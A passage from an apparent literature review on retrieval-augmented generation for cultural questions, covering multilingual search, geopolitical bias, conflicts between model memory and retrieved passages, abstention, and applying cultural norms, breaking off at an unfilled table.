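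CORAL helped weaker generators most. With GPT-OSS-120B as the planner, it raised BLEnD accuracy by 8.1 points for Llama-3.2-1B, 8.6 for Qwen3-1.7B and only 2.3 for Qwen3-8B. This pattern would fit either the planner's knowledge reaching the generators or retrieval supplying facts that stronger generators already contained. Planning and filtering still made a difference for Qwen3-8B, since the fixed designs all lowered its accuracy, by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

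The study lacks an obvious control, in which the planner answers the questions itself. Neither planner was among the six generators, so the results don't show whether retrieval improves on what the larger model could do alone. If Qwen3-235B scored 80% closed-book, a developer able to run it as a planner would do better to use it directly and skip the smaller model.

In this comparison, CORAL can also examine up to 15 passages in each round and keep the best, while the fixed designs pass their top five straight to the generator. On CLIcK, accuracy rose from 50.8% with pooled search to 57.4% when Qwen3-235B selected the editions, and adding query rewriting raised it to 58.9%. But this breakdown doesn't measure the critic's effect separately. Having the same critic filter 15 passages from the pooled index would show the effect of choosing the language alone.

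### Higher averages and wider gaps

The gap in the table is

gap = accuracy on the high-resource group − accuracy on the low-resource group

Without retrieval, Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.29 on the high-resource group and 55.65 on the low-resource group, a gap of 13.64 points. Searching English Wikipedia raised both scores but raised the high-resource score more, so the gap grew to 14.51. CORAL with the Qwen planner reduced the gap to 10.93, because it raised the low-resource score by 6.2 points over no retrieval and the high-resource score by 3.5.

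The increase with English Wikipedia, about 14 of the 1,553 questions in the low-resource group, is too small to mean much by itself. The per-language results for other generators include a clearer example. CORAL with GPT-OSS-120B raised Llama-3.2-1B's average accuracy from 53.0% to 61.1% but widened the gap between the groups from 12.3 to 15.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, CORAL with the Qwen planner narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.1 to 13.9 points.

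A smaller gap doesn't always mean the model has improved. Pooled search reduced Qwen3-8B's gap to 12.9 points only because it lowered accuracy for both groups, with a larger drop for the high-resource group. On questions about the US and UK, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.7%.

Results also varied within the low-resource group. With GPT-OSS-120B as the planner, Llama-3.2-3B gained 10.1 points on the Sundanese questions and lost 2.0 on the Assamese ones. For Sundanese, the planner often added Indonesian, a large neighbouring language, to the search. Assamese also has large neighbours, such as Bengali and Hindi, but neither was among the 13 languages.

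### A competition with little evidence about retrieval

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on an extended version of BLEnD that covers 33 language-culture pairs. Its main results come from the newly added data because some models may have been trained on the original test.

The top system on short-answer questions, from the team king001, used retrieval. It identified the region in the question, searched for passages about that region and gave them to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no documents. The results don't include GPT-5.2 without retrieval, so there is no way to tell whether the passages helped. Despite the equal averages, the retrieval system scored 10 points higher than GPT-4.1 on Basque questions and 14 points lower on Tamil questions about Singapore.

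Some of these differences may come from wording. The automatic scoring accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a reference answer, after adjustments for things like accents and word endings. When one team had people check its Persian answers, its accuracy was 18 points higher than under the automatic scoring.

Simorgh, a system for the multiple-choice questions, shows a simpler way to favour local sources. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, combine a score for matching words, known as BM25, with an embedding score for similar meaning:

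final score = (0.4 × BM25 + 0.6 × semantic similarity) × (1 + region bonus)

The bonus is 0.3 if the passage mentions the region and zero if it doesn't. A passage with a combined score of 0.65 that names Ethiopia rises to 0.845 and ranks above a general passage with 0.80. The five highest-scoring passages go to Qwen3-14B, which answers from parametric knowledge if the search returns nothing.

This rule takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but a text can mention a region without being about its culture. The rule gives the bonus to a travel article that names Ethiopia once, but not to a detailed description of an Amharic custom that never names the country. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail when the cultural reference is not explicit.

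The Simorgh paper says that retrieval made performance more stable across languages, but it gives no results for the same model without retrieval. Simorgh averaged 77.0% on the new multiple-choice data, while a Qwen3 baseline without retrieval scored 89.6%. Retrieval may not have caused this gap, because the models may differ in size and Simorgh used a compressed version of Qwen3-14B. Accuracy also remained lower for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese.

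The best evidence in the competition comes from another team, CultRAG, which compared results with and without retrieval. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that retrieval helped on questions about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes hurt on those about the UK and US. Qwen3-8B's losses on US and UK questions fit this pattern.

### When sources in different languages disagree

Some questions involve several groups whose sources give different answers. Li and colleagues (2024) introduced BordIRlines to test this problem with 720 questions, in 49 languages, about 251 disputed territories. For example, a model is asked in Spanish, Arabic and English which country Ceuta belongs to. It chooses from the claimant countries, with or without ten Wikipedia passages.

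Consistency is the percentage of matching answers when the researchers compare each language's answer with every other's. Geopolitical bias measures how much the answer depends on whose language the user speaks:

bias = 100 × (C − N) ÷ N

C is how often the model's answer matches the reference answer when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory. N is the same figure for the other claimants' languages. Without documents, Command-R 35B matched the reference answer 80.0% of the time in the controlling country's language and 61.0% in the others, so its bias was (80.0 − 61.0) / 61.0, or 31%.

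Four of the seven models, all from 2024, show the range of results. Each cell gives consistency first and bias second:

| Model | No documents | Question's language | Mixed languages | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 / 14.3 | 76.9 / 12.4 | 85.2 / 2.4 | 90.1 / 10.9 |
| Command-R 35B | 66.4 / 31.2 | 75.2 / 12.9 | 83.6 / 6.1 | 79.8 / 15.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.6 / 25.4 | 70.9 / 24.5 | 74.3 / 13.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 |
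| Command-R 7B | 77.0 / 3.5 | 59.5 / 45.8 | 68.0 / 40.9 | 72.1 / 29.8 |

For most models, mixing the claimants' languages with English gave more consistent and less biased answers than searching only in the question's language. Retrieval did not always reduce bias, which rose sharply for Command-R 7B with every choice of sources and also rose for the smallest Llama model.

Consistent answers can still be biased. Five of the seven models were more consistent with English sources alone than with mixed ones, probably because every user then got an answer from much the same text. For GPT-4o, however, the English sources left more bias. The choice of sources can also change which side a model favours. When another experiment supplied passages in a different language from the question, the bias turned negative for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, meaning that they agreed with the reference answer more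 often in the other claimants' languages.

Wikipedia may make such conflicts look milder than they are, because its editions share a policy of neutrality. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues repeated the test with articles from state media to see whether the result holds when the sources openly take sides. This is not an independent replication, because the two studies share several authors and use the same four main models. It also provides little evidence about current models.

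For every model, pooling the claimants' state media gave more consistent and less biased answers than using only one country's media. But pooling also gave the lowest agreement with the reference answers. State media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. Wikipedia has an advantage because the reference answers also come from Wikipedia. Even so, the results show that models' answers can be consistent across languages but less accurate by this standard.

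Answers were most divided when the model was given a country's English-language state media and asked the question in that country's own language. Bias then exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R 35B, meaning their agreement with the reference answer was more than twice as high in the controlling country's language as in the others. Li, Haider and colleagues suggest that articles for foreign readers may be more polarizing and that models may more readily adopt claims written in English.

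Given these results, the search should depend on the kind of question. For an everyday custom, the system should look for sources about the relevant culture in any language. For a disputed claim, it should include sources from each side and tell the user that the sources conflict. Searching only in the user's language is especially risky if a few governments supply much of the text in that language. State media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text for training models, and more than half of those pages come from outlets under state editorial control.

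## When models follow the evidence and when they return to memory

Once a passage reaches the prompt, the model can take its answer from the passage or from memory, meaning its parametric knowledge. Either can be wrong, which gives four cases:

| Memory | Evidence | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the remembered answer |
| Wrong | Right | Adopt the answer in the evidence |
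| Wrong | Wrong | Decline to answer, or search again |

The two middle cases are knowledge conflicts, and so is the last if the two wrong answers differ. A model that remembers nothing about the subject counts as having wrong memory. The model can't detect which case applies, so it can only estimate which source is more likely to be right. For a culture with little coverage in the training data, that will more often be the passage.

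Most research on whether models follow retrieved evidence or their memory uses general facts, such as what a drug treats or what California's minimum wage was. None of the studies introduced in this section was designed to test cultural knowledge.

### Stubbornness and persuasion in ten languages

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, tested six models with a framework called CLEAR, released in January 2026. They used 898 questions from PopQA, the Wikidata questions that Mallen and colleagues built, and 1,000 true-or-false questions that need some reasoning. CLEAR has four tasks:

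1. The model answers in each language without documents, which shows what it remembers.
2. It answers again with one passage in the language of the question.
3. The passage is in a different language from the question.
4. Two passages in different languages contradict each other.

Two rates describe the results. The stubborn rate is the share of correct remembered answers that the model keeps when the passage is wrong. The persuasion rate is the share of wrong remembered answers that it corrects when the passage is right. A higher rate is better in both cases, despite the names.

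The table gives averages over the six models for the second task, with the languages in order of closed-book accuracy on PopQA. All figures are percentages:

| Language | PopQA, closed-book | PopQA, stubborn | PopQA, persuaded | True/false, stubborn | True/false, persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47 | 13.7 | 81.3 | 30.7 | 86.3 |
| German | 44 | 13.4 | 81.0 | 30.3 | 86.8 |
| French | 43 | 12.8 | 80.5 | 29.9 | 86.5 |
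| Afrikaans | 39 | 10.7 | 83.2 | 29.7 | 85.7 |
| Turkish | 36 | 13.2 | 81.5 | 25.1 | 86.8 |
| Swahili | 31 | 11.1 | 77.7 | 28.2 | 81.1 |
| Icelandic | 31 | 14.3 | 79.3 | 30.5 | 82.5 |
| Chinese | 28 | 16.4 | 83.0 | 28.3 | 85.7 |
| Japanese | 28 | 15.3 | 82.4 | 26.0 | 87.6 |
| Bengali | 21 | 12.4 | 78.5 | 25.9 | 85.5 |

On PopQA, the models gave up a correct answer about seven times in eight when the passage contradicted it, partly because the prompt told them to answer from the passage. They kept their earlier answers more often on the true-or-false questions, but this result is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues see it as stronger resistance when knowledge is part of a chain of reasoning, though a model that guesses between two options will also repeat its earlier answer half the time.

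They also suggest that Chinese and Japanese have the highest stubborn rates on PopQA because the models' knowledge is more secure in those languages. The closed-book scores don't support this, since only Bengali scored lower than these two. Perhaps the few facts the models knew in Chinese and Japanese were mostly famous ones, which are harder to override.

Memory varies far more between languages than either rate does. To see what this means for a weakly stored culture, let m be the share of questions that memory gets right, e the share of passages that are right, S the stubborn rate and P the persuasion rate. If the model is right whenever both sources are right and wrong whenever both are wrong, then

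accuracy = m·e + m(1 − e)·S + (1 − m)·e·P

With the PopQA averages (S = 0.13 and P = 0.81) and passages that are right 60% of the time, retrieval raises accuracy from 20% to 52% for a culture the model remembers poorly, but lowers it from 80% to 62% for one it remembers well. At these rates, retrieval helps roughly when the passages are right more often than memory is. The calculation assumes that memory and passages err independently, and that a model gives up strong and weak memories equally easily. It still shows why a mediocre collection can be worth searching for questions about Ethiopia but not Spain, and that accuracy for the weakly stored culture then depends almost entirely on the collection.

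Smaller models had more trouble using correct passages in some languages. Aya-Expanse-8B corrected 87.3% of its errors in English but only 70.3% in Swahili and 67.9% in Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected more of its errors in Swahili (82.9%) and Bengali (83.8%) than in English (76.1%).

When the passage and the question were in different languages on PopQA, passages in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans corrected errors about names better than passages in Chinese, Japanese or Bengali. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the first three languages share the Latin alphabet with most of the names. For a culture whose names are usually written in another script, the advantage might disappear or reverse.

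When two passages in different languages disagreed, the language of the question had a large effect on accuracy. On PopQA questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer correctly from memory in both languages, it gave the right answer 79.5% of the time when the question was in the language of the true passage, and 37.6% when it was in the language of the false one. When its memory was wrong in both languages, the figures were 65.2% and 16.6%. If someone asks in English about an Ethiopian custom, and the search returns a mistaken English page and an accurate Amharic one, the model will probably repeat the English page's mistake.

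### Evidence in a language the model reads poorly

A model can also misread a correct passage. Da Silva and Eicher (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* by giving five models the same 150 articles in 18 languages. The questions and answers were always in English, so only the language of the article changed. The articles come from the Jehovah's Witnesses' online library, which human translators produce in many languages that other tests leave out.

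The score was token F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On questions that required inference or a view of the whole article, the models scored 0.456 with the English text. The average for 16 other languages was 0.078 lower, a loss of about 17%. That average excludes Portuguese, which served as a separate comparison because it is well-resourced.

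As a control, four of the models answered 36 of the questions closed-book and scored 0.285. The context gain in the table is the improvement over that score:

| Language of the article | Loss compared with English | Context gain |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.147 |
| Swahili | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Portuguese | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| Fon | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Aymara | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.120 | 0.016 |

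Giving the models an article in Fon, a language of Benin, had almost no benefit by this measure. However, the control is small, and its closed-book prompt invited the models to use what they knew, while the open-book prompt forbade it. A model that obeyed the open-book prompt but understood no Fon should have scored well below 0.285, so the models probably understood some of the text.

Part of the loss may also come from the scoring. Portuguese already accounts for most of the average loss, although these models read it well. The loss was also larger for questions about a stated fact (0.242) than for questions about an article's purpose (0.044). Both results would make sense if models reading English copied the article's wording, which matches the English reference answer, while models reading another language had to translate and chose different words.

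Wording explains the extra loss in Fon, Aymara and Quechua less convincingly, since a model has to translate from Portuguese too. Human raters also favoured answers based on better-resourced languages in 61.6% of the 138 comparisons where they had a preference.

The loss affected strong models too. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but also the largest average loss, 0.101, while GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest, 0.062. Poor comprehension may be one reason searching only a culture's own small Wikipedia lowered accuracy in the CORAL experiments. The loss could be larger for cultural sources, because da Silva and Eicher used translations from English, and local writers assume more background knowledge when they write for local readers.

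### Passages that are related but insufficient

Many retrieved passages don't settle the question. The model should then answer from memory if it can do so correctly, and otherwise abstain.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieved text of any kind made leading models of 2024 abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had them. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this change is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient.

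Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved text is insufficient, so a system that always abstained in those cases would lose correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from whether the text was sufficient and how confident the language model was. Their system declines to answer when the predicted risk of error is too high, which raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions it answered. Models trained directly to answer "I don't know" did less well and still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

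Later studies examine particular kinds of insufficient evidence. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tests models on passages that name only the broad category to which the answer belongs. For example, one question asks which disease lovastatin treats. The answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia. The models chose from five diseases and "Not enough information to tell".

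Such passages made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer more often. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the questions when the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its category, and 55.3% when it named the category. After adjusting for differences between the questions, Rayeed and colleagues estimated an average drop in abstention of 13.8 percentage points. About half of the extra answers were wrong. At that rate, the extra answers help overall only if a wrong answer does less harm than a correct answer does good.

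The category name itself caused the problem. The models declined 17.4 points less often when the researchers replaced the exact disease with its category than when they deleted the sentence. Neither telling the models to decline if the page named only a category nor using a 14-billion-parameter model solved the problem.

Cultural searches must often return such passages. For example, when asked about Ethiopia's most popular team, a system found a general passage about Ethiopian sport.

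In medicine, a category can lead to a short list of candidates. When Rayeed and colleagues supplied the right category, their reference list of diseases contained the answer 98.5% of the time. The best automatic version, which had to find the category on the page and then choose from the list, recovered only 26.8% of the answers. Few cultures have a comparable list of their customs, so a second, narrower search is the more realistic remedy.

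The evidence may also cover only part of a question. Someone might ask what to wear to a funeral and what to bring, and the retrieved passage might mention only clothes. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions like this, where a model should answer one part and decline the other. Most earlier tests score one answer per question, so they can't detect whether a model does this.

### True passages about the wrong place or time

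An accurate passage can still lead to a wrong answer if it is about another place, period or person. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares such passages with false ones. For a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, the out-of-scope passage correctly gives the 2016 figure, while the false passage gives that figure as the one for 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer. The test has 959 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain.

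When shown only the out-of-scope passage, six open models switched to that wrong answer on 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. The rate was 75.4% when they saw only the false passage.

Adding a passage with the right answer reduced the first kind of error to 0.9%. False passages still misled the models 21.0% of the time overall. The rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did.

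The models often failed to identify passages that were about something else, even though each passage stated its place and date. On a sample of 200 questions, they classified only 62.4% of these out-of-scope passages as inapplicable. Even when they classified a passage correctly, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given only that passage.

Of the general tests, this one probably most resembles an ordinary cultural error. A retrieved page about weddings in another province is usually accurate but irrelevant, like the NormAd passages about the right country but the wrong situation. The results suggest that finding one relevant passage matters more than removing every irrelevant one.

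*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) supports this with 125 questions about Wikidata facts. Four models received 50 facts per question, always including those that led to the answer. Replacing all the other facts with ones about an unrelated subject changed token F1 by only 0.003. But unrelated facts are easier to ignore than facts about a neighbouring culture.

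### Training a model to return to its memory

False passages reduce accuracy most on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions with made-up evidence. On questions the model could answer closed-book, its accuracy with false passages was 28.5% for single-step questions, 32.5% for multi-step questions and 19.8% when the evidence contained several contradictions.

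The paper's remedy, Knowledgeable-R1, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. In this case, the reward is for a correct answer. For each training question, the procedure compares three things:

1. The model answers without the passage. The training reinforces the better answers, which improves recall.
2. The model answers with the passage. The training reinforces these answers too when they are right.
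3. The procedure takes the answers from the first step and calculates how likely the model would have been to give them with the passage in view. If they are better than the others, it makes them more likely.

The third step is needed because a model that sees a convincing passage hardly ever tries its remembered answer, so ordinary training has nothing to reward. The method scores each answer against the others for the same prompt:

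advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Passages are usually helpful, so remembered answers would often get a negative score and the model would learn to avoid answering from memory. The method therefore multiplies these negative scores by a factor between 0.01 and 1. In training on these questions, the factor soon settled at 0.01, so remembered answers that did badly received almost no penalty.

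After training, accuracy on the same three sets rose to 66.0%, 89.6% and 79.6%. Results for all four cases are available for the set with several contradictions. (The paper labels them as multi-step, but they match the scores for this set.) The comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only answers written with the passage in view:

| Memory | Evidence | Ordinary training (%) | Knowledgeable-R1 (%) |
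|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4 | 22.6 |

The gain is largest where memory is right and the evidence is wrong, but there is a small loss where memory is wrong and the evidence is right. This tradeoff is less favorable for a weakly stored culture. If memory is right on 20% of questions and the evidence on 80%, independently of each other, the 33-point gain applies to 4% of the questions and the 3-point loss to 64%.

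The last row offsets this, but the result is strange because a model with two wrong sources shouldn't be right more than a fifth of the time. The training may have improved recall in general or taught the model to recognize made-up evidence. The results over all questions fit either explanation. With false passages in the prompt, the trained model scored 37.3% on this set, while the untrained model scored 25.8% with no passages.

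To see why false text wins so easily, Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in small open models. Earlier researchers had thought that some heads promote memory while others promote the text in the prompt, but Li, Chen and Tong found that the same head can do both. In tests of Gemma-2b with a single false sentence in the prompt, they picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer. When the false claim came in a coherent paragraph instead, removing two of these heads lowered that probability.

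Switching off attention heads is therefore unreliable. With a coherent false paragraph, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the three most useful heads raised this to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14. The researchers' own method runs the model twice and uses the output of selected heads from the first run to steer the second. It can push the model towards memory or towards the text, but someone has to choose the direction, which requires knowing which source to trust.

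### The instruction to answer only from the context

Developers often tell a model to answer only from the supplied text. This instruction should stop parametric fallback, so the model avoids errors from memory but also can't use what it remembers correctly.

Models do obey an instruction to answer only from supplied evidence. Canedo tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared a strict prompt ("answer using only the provided facts") with a permissive one that also allowed the model's own knowledge. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored an F1 of 0.035 under the strict instruction and 0.299 under the permissive one. If only the open-book prompt contains the strict instruction, a measurement of context gain mixes the instruction's effect with that of the documents. Canedo had made this mistake himself and withdrew an earlier finding that retrieved facts hurt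 performance on harder questions.

A developer will mainly want to know what the instruction costs when the retrieved facts are correct. The table gives the permissive score minus the strict score, so a positive number means that the strict prompt did worse. The two columns come from the same answers, with different rules for reading them:

| What the model knew without documents | Free-text answers accepted | Only labelled answers accepted |
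|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.012 | −0.090 |
| A little | 0.042 | −0.034 |
| The answer | 0.127 | 0.024 |
| All questions | 0.045 | −0.039 |

Only the strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:". The scoring software looked for that line first, then searched the free text for an answer. Without the second step, it scored permissive answers lower because of their format, and the overall effect changed sign. The effect was statistically significant both with and without that step.

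Either way, the strict prompt did relatively worst where the model already knew the answer. Canedo does not accept that the instruction blocks useful memories, although the result fits that explanation, because the scoring rule changes which rows show a real loss in performance. He treats the loss as unmeasured. A fair test would use the same answer format in both prompts.

Wang and colleagues avoided the format problem by using multiple choice. They told models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain if none did. When models had the right passage, this instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%. When they had only an out-of-scope passage, it lowered correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0% and raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9%. It also cut wrong answers by about half in that case, but it removed far more correct answers than wrong ones.

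In tests of small models, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that prompts for abstention also fail when a passage contains a plausible but false answer. The passage looks like sufficient evidence, so a model told to abstain only when evidence is insufficient will use it.

A strict prompt makes more sense for cultures the model knows poorly. Under the permissive prompt, Canedo replaced the right facts with those for another question. The models then scored 0.551 on questions they had known the answer to and 0.006 on those they had not. For the second group, a strict prompt would have had almost no useful memory to suppress, and it is better for the model to abstain than to invent a custom.

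### What changes when the facts are cultural

Some cultural results from earlier sections fit the general pattern. Pooled search made Qwen3-8B less accurate on everyday questions about the US and UK, and GPT-4o's notes on Egyptian daily life made Gemma2-9B-IT less accurate on ArabCulture. In both cases, context of uncertain relevance led the model to wrong answers on questions it would otherwise have got right. There is little reason to expect different behaviour for short facts with one answer, such as the name of a dish or a football club.

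Wrong passages probably won't reduce accuracy as much on cultural questions the model knows little about. The 29.3% in MisleadQA and the 20–33% accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B both come from questions that the model could already answer. When the model knows little, it has few correct answers to lose, so accuracy barely changes. But a user who might have been told "I don't know" instead gets a false claim with a source attached, and accuracy scores don't measure that difference.

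The four cases also assume that a question has one right answer, but many cultural questions have several. Local people often disagreed about children's snacks in BLEnD, for example. If the model remembers one snack and the passage names another, both may be right, perhaps for different regions or generations. The best response would give both and say where each applies. A model gets no credit for this under stubborn and persuasion rates, and training it to choose one answer could make it worse at giving both.

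Most of the models were also small or from 2025 and earlier, and several studies switched their reasoning off. A current model that reasons before answering may be better at noticing that a passage is about the wrong province. Researchers could test this with MSQA's linked sources by giving a model the right source, the same source with a false answer, and a true page about a neighbouring culture, then comparing its results on questions it could and couldn't answer closed-book.

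## From cultural facts to judgement and writing

A model can accept a true passage and still fail to use it well. It has to identify when the fact applies to the situation, then turn it into sound advice or a believable story. In 2025, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested the same models on multiple-choice questions and on stories. The models they tested are old now, but few studies cover both tasks.

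### A knowledge base against web search

The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, all small models from 2024. The researchers built a curated knowledge base of about 468,000 short entries from four sources:

- **CultureAtlas** supplied 239,376 summaries of Wikipedia articles about cultures and norms.
- **Cube** supplied 198,896 names of landmarks, art forms and dishes, each with its country.
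- **CultureBank** supplied 22,990 descriptions of everyday practices, drawn from TikTok and Reddit.
- **SeeGULL** supplied 6,871 stereotypes, in sentences such as "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional."

For each question, the system retrieved the five entries closest in meaning. One version gave the model all five, and a filtered version had the model discard any it judged irrelevant. Of the three models, only Gemini could also use Google search grounding.

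The multiple-choice tests were about 34,000 English BLEnD questions on ten countries and NormAd's stories. The researchers ran NormAd twice, once naming only the country and once adding a value to uphold, such as respect and modesty. The best method depended on the model:

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Search | Knowledge base, unfiltered | Filtered knowledge base or no documents |
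| NormAd, country | Search | Filtered knowledge base | Filtered knowledge base |
| NormAd, country and value | Search | No documents | No significant difference |

Search significantly improved Gemini's accuracy on all three tests. The knowledge base improved accuracy much less. On BLEnD, its best version averaged 80.5% across the three models, which was not significantly better than using no documents (p = .09). With so many questions, even a small improvement should have been detectable.

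Poor coverage probably explains much of this. Cube supplied over 40% of the entries, but only one of its eight countries, the United States, was among the ten in the BLEnD test. About 19% of the CultureAtlas entries and 25% of the CultureBank entries were also about the United States. On questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% without documents, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74.2% with search.

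Correct answers given with access to the knowledge base didn't always come from a retrieved fact. On the question about Ethiopia's most popular sport team, some versions correctly chose "coffee" although no retrieved entry named the club. The wrong options were Korean, Iranian and Spanish clubs, so a general entry about sport in Ethiopia may have been enough to rule them out. Without the options, the model would have needed the club's name.

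### The right country and the wrong situation

Elimination helps less on NormAd, where the model has to decide whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that retrieved entries often matched only part of the question. In one story, Sarah greets everyone individually at a friend's gathering in Egypt. An entry on Egyptian table manners would match the country, and one on greetings in Japan would match the situation. A similarity search could rank both highly, but neither would be enough to judge whether Sarah's behaviour was acceptable.

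The prompt may have made these entries more misleading. It presented them as "supporting information" and told the model not to make inferences beyond what it was given. The BLEnD prompt instead told the model to use its background knowledge if the entries didn't help. Filtering reduced the errors on NormAd only to a limited extent, perhaps because the model that filtered the entries was the same one they misled.

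A newer study found a similar problem in open-ended advice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B questions in which a norm matters although the user doesn't mention it. Someone who asks about sunscreen, for example, may also need to know what clothing is appropriate. The researchers compared norms retrieved from a collection with norms that a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote for the exact situation. The table gives the percentage of answers that included at least one claim matching the reference norms, on two sets of questions:

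| Guidance for Qwen3.5-4B | SafeWorld (%) | CultureBank (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.3 |
| Three norms retrieved by matching words | 50.9 | 45.3 |
| Three norms retrieved by meaning | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| Norms written by Qwen3.5-9B | 72.7 | 67.7 |
| Norms written by Qwen3.5-9B after training | 76.8 | 81.6 |

Retrieved norms lowered the score on both sets, by more than 30 points on CultureBank. The collection came from only 610 norms in 124 countries and regions, about five for each, so the search could rarely have found one that fitted the question. The result therefore doesn't show that retrieval is bad for advice in general.

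The written norms are parametric knowledge from a larger model, like the notes that GPT-4o wrote for smaller models in the experiments by Tonga and colleagues. On SafeWorld, most of the gain came before the second model was trained. When people graded answers to 50 SafeWorld questions, the trained writer did no better than an untrained one that had seen three examples. Training was more useful on CultureBank, where it brought the score back to slightly above the level without guidance. The average share of an answer's claims that matched the reference rose from 17.2% without guidance to 28.1%.

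### When the prompt contains the right norm

Researchers testing whether a model can apply a norm need to give it one that certainly fits. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. The norms came from Cultural Atlas, a website that describes customs by country, and a language model wrote a scenario around each one. In an Indonesian example, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present. The norm is that people don't open gifts immediately, so the host should put it aside.

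The models gave their advice in free text, and two other models judged whether it agreed with the documented norm. The scores are percentages of answers that did:

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm, without the country | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
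| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Even the 8-billion-parameter model gave suitable advice more than 90% of the time when it was given the country and the true norm. Models therefore have little trouble applying a single norm that fits the situation. Naming the country helped mainly with norms that went against the models' usual advice, perhaps because a model is more likely to follow an unfamiliar norm when told where it applies.

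The models applied a false norm nearly as readily as a true one. When the prompt claimed that Indonesians open gifts immediately, for example, a model would usually advise the host to do so. Even on questions they had answered correctly from the country alone, Llama and Gemma kept to the right advice only about a quarter of the time, and Qwen about half. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from reading the false norm, both models recovered the right answer to more than 85% of such questions, so the false norm had overridden their knowledge without erasing it.

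A false norm misled Qwen even more often when it appeared to have a source. In a smaller sample, Qwen gave the right advice 48% of the time when the prompt simply stated the false norm, but only 5% when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. The figure rose to 91% when the user expressed doubt about the norm. Retrieved passages usually come with a source, so their effect is probably closer to the guide's.

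Arif and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on examples in which the right response was to correct the false norm first. When the norm was false, the share of good advice rose from 17–41% to 85–92%, with similar results for countries left out of the training. When the norm was true, it fell by 5 to 7 points. That trade-off may not be worthwhile for a system with a reliable collection, but it probably is for one that searches the open web.

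### Combining several norms

Real situations often involve more than one norm. *CultureForest* (2026) tests such situations with 5,378 questions from 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms from Cultural Atlas. In one question, a young Afghan man wants to greet his female cousin at a family engagement party. He shouldn't offer his left hand, touch her beyond an initial handshake or wink at her. Each wrong option breaks one of these norms. In the correct option, he puts his right hand on his chest and greets her from a comfortable distance.

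The questions come in three forms. In the easy one, the model chooses among the four options. In the medium one, it judges each option separately and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. In the hard one, it has no options and writes its own advice, which a small trained model scores from −100 to 100. The prompt doesn't contain the norms in any of the three, so the main results measure the models' knowledge as well as their ability to apply it:

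| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
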